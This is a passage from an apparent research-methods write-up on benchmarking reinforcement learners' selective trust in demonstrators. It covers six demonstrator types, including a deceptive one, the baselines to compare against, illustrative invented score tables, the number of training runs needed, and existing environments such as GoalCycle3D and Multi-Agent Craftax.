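The two negative numbers cancel. With four spheres, a demonstrator on a wrong circuit alternately loses and earns 1, so *E* stays close to zero and CT can take almost any value. Scoring the demonstrator by its own reward would avoid these problems but mix two different scales. Reporting how many points the learner gains or loses is simpler.

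### Six kinds of demonstrator

A test of selective trust needs demonstrators that differ in goals, skill and honesty. A designer could use these six conditions in the orchard.

| Demonstrator | What a selective learner should achieve |
|---|---|
| Skilled, same goal | A clear gain over learning alone |
| Skilled, different goal | A gain at the river crossing and no loss at the fork |
| Partly aligned, such as a picker that wants apples and mushrooms equally | A gain where the two goals agree and no loss elsewhere |
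| Unskilled | No loss beyond the cost of finding out |
| Deceptive, helpful until the stakes are high | A limited loss, and no repeat of it |
| A mixed group of all five | Nearly the gain it would make if it knew whom to trust |

The "no loss" standard needs a small tolerance, because a learner needs time to discover that a demonstrator is useless. The designer should set this tolerance before seeing the results. No learner can detect a deceptive adviser that imitates an honest one perfectly, so the deceptive condition mainly tests how much the learner risks by trusting an adviser.

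The learner must not receive the demonstrators' goals or be able to guess them from appearance. Each demonstrator can keep the same colour throughout an episode, so that the learner recognises it when they meet again, but the designer should reassign colours and starting positions between episodes. Otherwise the learner could memorise that the red demonstrator is unreliable, much as Fung and colleagues' agents could learn to distrust whichever agent stood on their left.

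Keeping the map the same while changing the demonstrator also helps. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* tested human players on two versions of each maze, one where the other agent shared the player's goal and one where it did not. If a learner does worse when the goals differ, the difficulty of the maze can't be the reason.

### Whom to compare the learner with

The most important comparison is with a solo learner that has the same network, extra training tasks and number of steps in the environment. CT instead uses the tested agent's own score when the expert is absent as its baseline. This baseline is too low if training beside experts has made the agent dependent on them, as happened to one of Ndousse and colleagues' novices.

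For example, suppose an expert scores 100, and an agent scores 100 when the expert stays, 50 when the expert leaves halfway and 0 alone. The agent's CT is 0.75. If a separately trained solo learner scores 80, the agent scores 20 more than the solo learner when the expert stays and 30 less when the expert leaves, so on average it would have done better without social learning. This difference didn't matter in GoalCycle3D, where separately trained solo learners also scored nothing, but it would matter in an easier game. A designer should therefore test the agent alone and also train a separate solo learner.

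Demonstrators can also help a learner by changing the environment. In Multi-Agent Craftax, the survival game that Ye and colleagues built, when agents used a crafting table, it was their own less than 10% of the time. For the solo comparison, the researchers therefore left the experts in the world but made them invisible to the learner, which could still use their tables. Any difference between learning with visible and invisible experts would then come from watching them.

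It is also useful to compare the learner with one that chooses at random among its own action and those the other agents suggest. Random choice produced most of the average gain that Derstroff and colleagues measured on their robot tasks, so beating a solo learner is not enough to show that a learner knows whom to trust.

The last comparison is with an ideal learner, which has the same network as the tested learner but also receives each demonstrator's true goal, skill and honesty. If the ideal learner does no better than the solo learner in a given condition, the demonstrators offer no benefit there, and the condition can only test whether they do harm. If the ideal learner does much better than the solo learner but the tested learner does not, the tested learner is probably failing to judge the demonstrators, since the same network can use their demonstrations when it has this information.

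### How an average hides a loss

The scores in this table are invented. They give the number of apples that each learner picks per episode.

| Demonstrator | Solo | Random choice | Tested learner | Ideal learner | Tested minus solo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled, same goal | 50 | 80 | 88 | 90 | +38 |
| Skilled, different goal | 50 | 48 | 56 | 60 | +6 |
| Partly aligned | 50 | 62 | 70 | 75 | +20 |
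| Unskilled | 50 | 40 | 49 | 50 | −1 |
| Deceptive | 50 | 30 | 8 | 50 | −42 |
| Mixed group | 50 | 55 | 77 | 85 | +27 |
| **Average** | **50** | **52.5** | **58** | **68.3** | **+8** |

On average, the tested learner beats both the solo learner and random choice. With a skilled demonstrator that shares its goal, it gets 38 of the 40 extra apples the ideal learner gets. But with the deceiver, it loses 42 of the 50 apples it could have picked alone. This is worse than random choice, because the deceiver first earns the learner's trust, and the learner then follows it more often than a random chooser would.

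The average also depends on how common each condition is. Over the other five conditions, the tested learner gains 18 apples on average. If more than 30% of episodes involved a lone deceiver, it would do worse overall than the solo learner. A designer seldom knows this percentage in advance, so a report should give the result for every condition and highlight the worst one.

A learner that ignored the other agents would score 50 in every row. It would avoid negative transfer but gain nothing from them, so a learner should have to pass both parts of the test.

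The designer should also record how often the learner sees each demonstrator, because a learner may avoid being misled only because it never saw the deceiver. Ye and colleagues found that agents in Multi-Agent Craftax did not stay close to one another unless they earned a bonus for it, and that the bonus lowered their other rewards. They suggest that the distance between agents may explain why learners gained nothing from the experts.

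### Differences between training runs

Learners that differ only in their random starting conditions can end up very different. Ndousse and colleagues gave no confidence intervals for their main experiment because the scores of the five runs split so sharply.

Five training runs are too few to rule out an occasional gullible learner. If each run has a one-in-five chance of producing one, five runs will produce no gullible learners about 33% of the time. The designer would need 14 runs to bring that chance below 5%.

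Averaging each condition over the learners can also hide failures. Suppose six learners each lose 42 apples in a different condition and gain 10 in each of the other five. The average in every condition is then a gain of about 1.3 apples, even though every learner does badly in one condition. The designer can avoid this by finding each learner's worst condition before averaging.

### New demonstrators and changing goals

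A learner might pass all six conditions by memorising the demonstrators it trained with. The final test should therefore use new demonstrators, including some with goals that never appeared in training, such as gathering firewood. It should also include new forms of deception, because a learner trained only with deceivers that give ten good answers before giving bad ones may trust any adviser that has given eleven good answers.

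The human recordings in GoalCycle3D were a test of this sort, since the agent had trained only with scripted experts. But all the recordings came from one member of the research team, and Bhoopchand and colleagues acknowledge that they can't generalise from one person. A recording also can't react to the learner, so testing a rival that turns left only when the learner is watching requires a demonstrator that responds during the episode.

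Some demonstrators should change goals partway through an episode. For example, an apple picker might fill its basket and start looking for mushrooms. The designer can then count how many apples the learner misses before it stops following that demonstrator, and compare this number with the result for an ideal learner that knows about the change immediately.

Other episodes should change the learner's own goal. If the learner now needs mushrooms, the picker it had rightly ignored at the fork becomes the best guide. A learner that keeps only a low trust score for that picker may keep ignoring it. GoalCycle3D does not cover this case because the correct order stays the same throughout each episode.

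### Existing benchmarks

A brief search found no benchmarks from 2025 or 2026 that test reinforcement learners with demonstrators whose goals vary, but it was too limited to rule them out. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* uses a maze game in which demonstrators' goals vary, but the game was designed to study people.

Multi-Agent Craftax (2025) is the closest environment for artificial learners that the search found. Ye and colleagues adapted the CT formula to compare agents trained under different conditions, instead of testing a single trained agent three times. They obtained about −0.06 without the training aid from Ndousse and colleagues and −0.01 with it, both with an uncertainty of about 0.08. A caption in the paper swaps the two figures. The experts and learners had the same reward rules, so the experiment does not test whether a learner can reject a skilled agent with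 a different goal.

A designer could change that by rewarding each expert for only some of the game's 22 achievements. Many achievements require the same early steps, such as building a crafting table, so an expert with a different goal would still demonstrate something useful before its path diverged from the learner's. The game can run 100 million training steps in under an hour on one graphics processor. At that speed, training 14 learners separately in each of the six conditions would take about three and a half days, not counting the time to train the experts.
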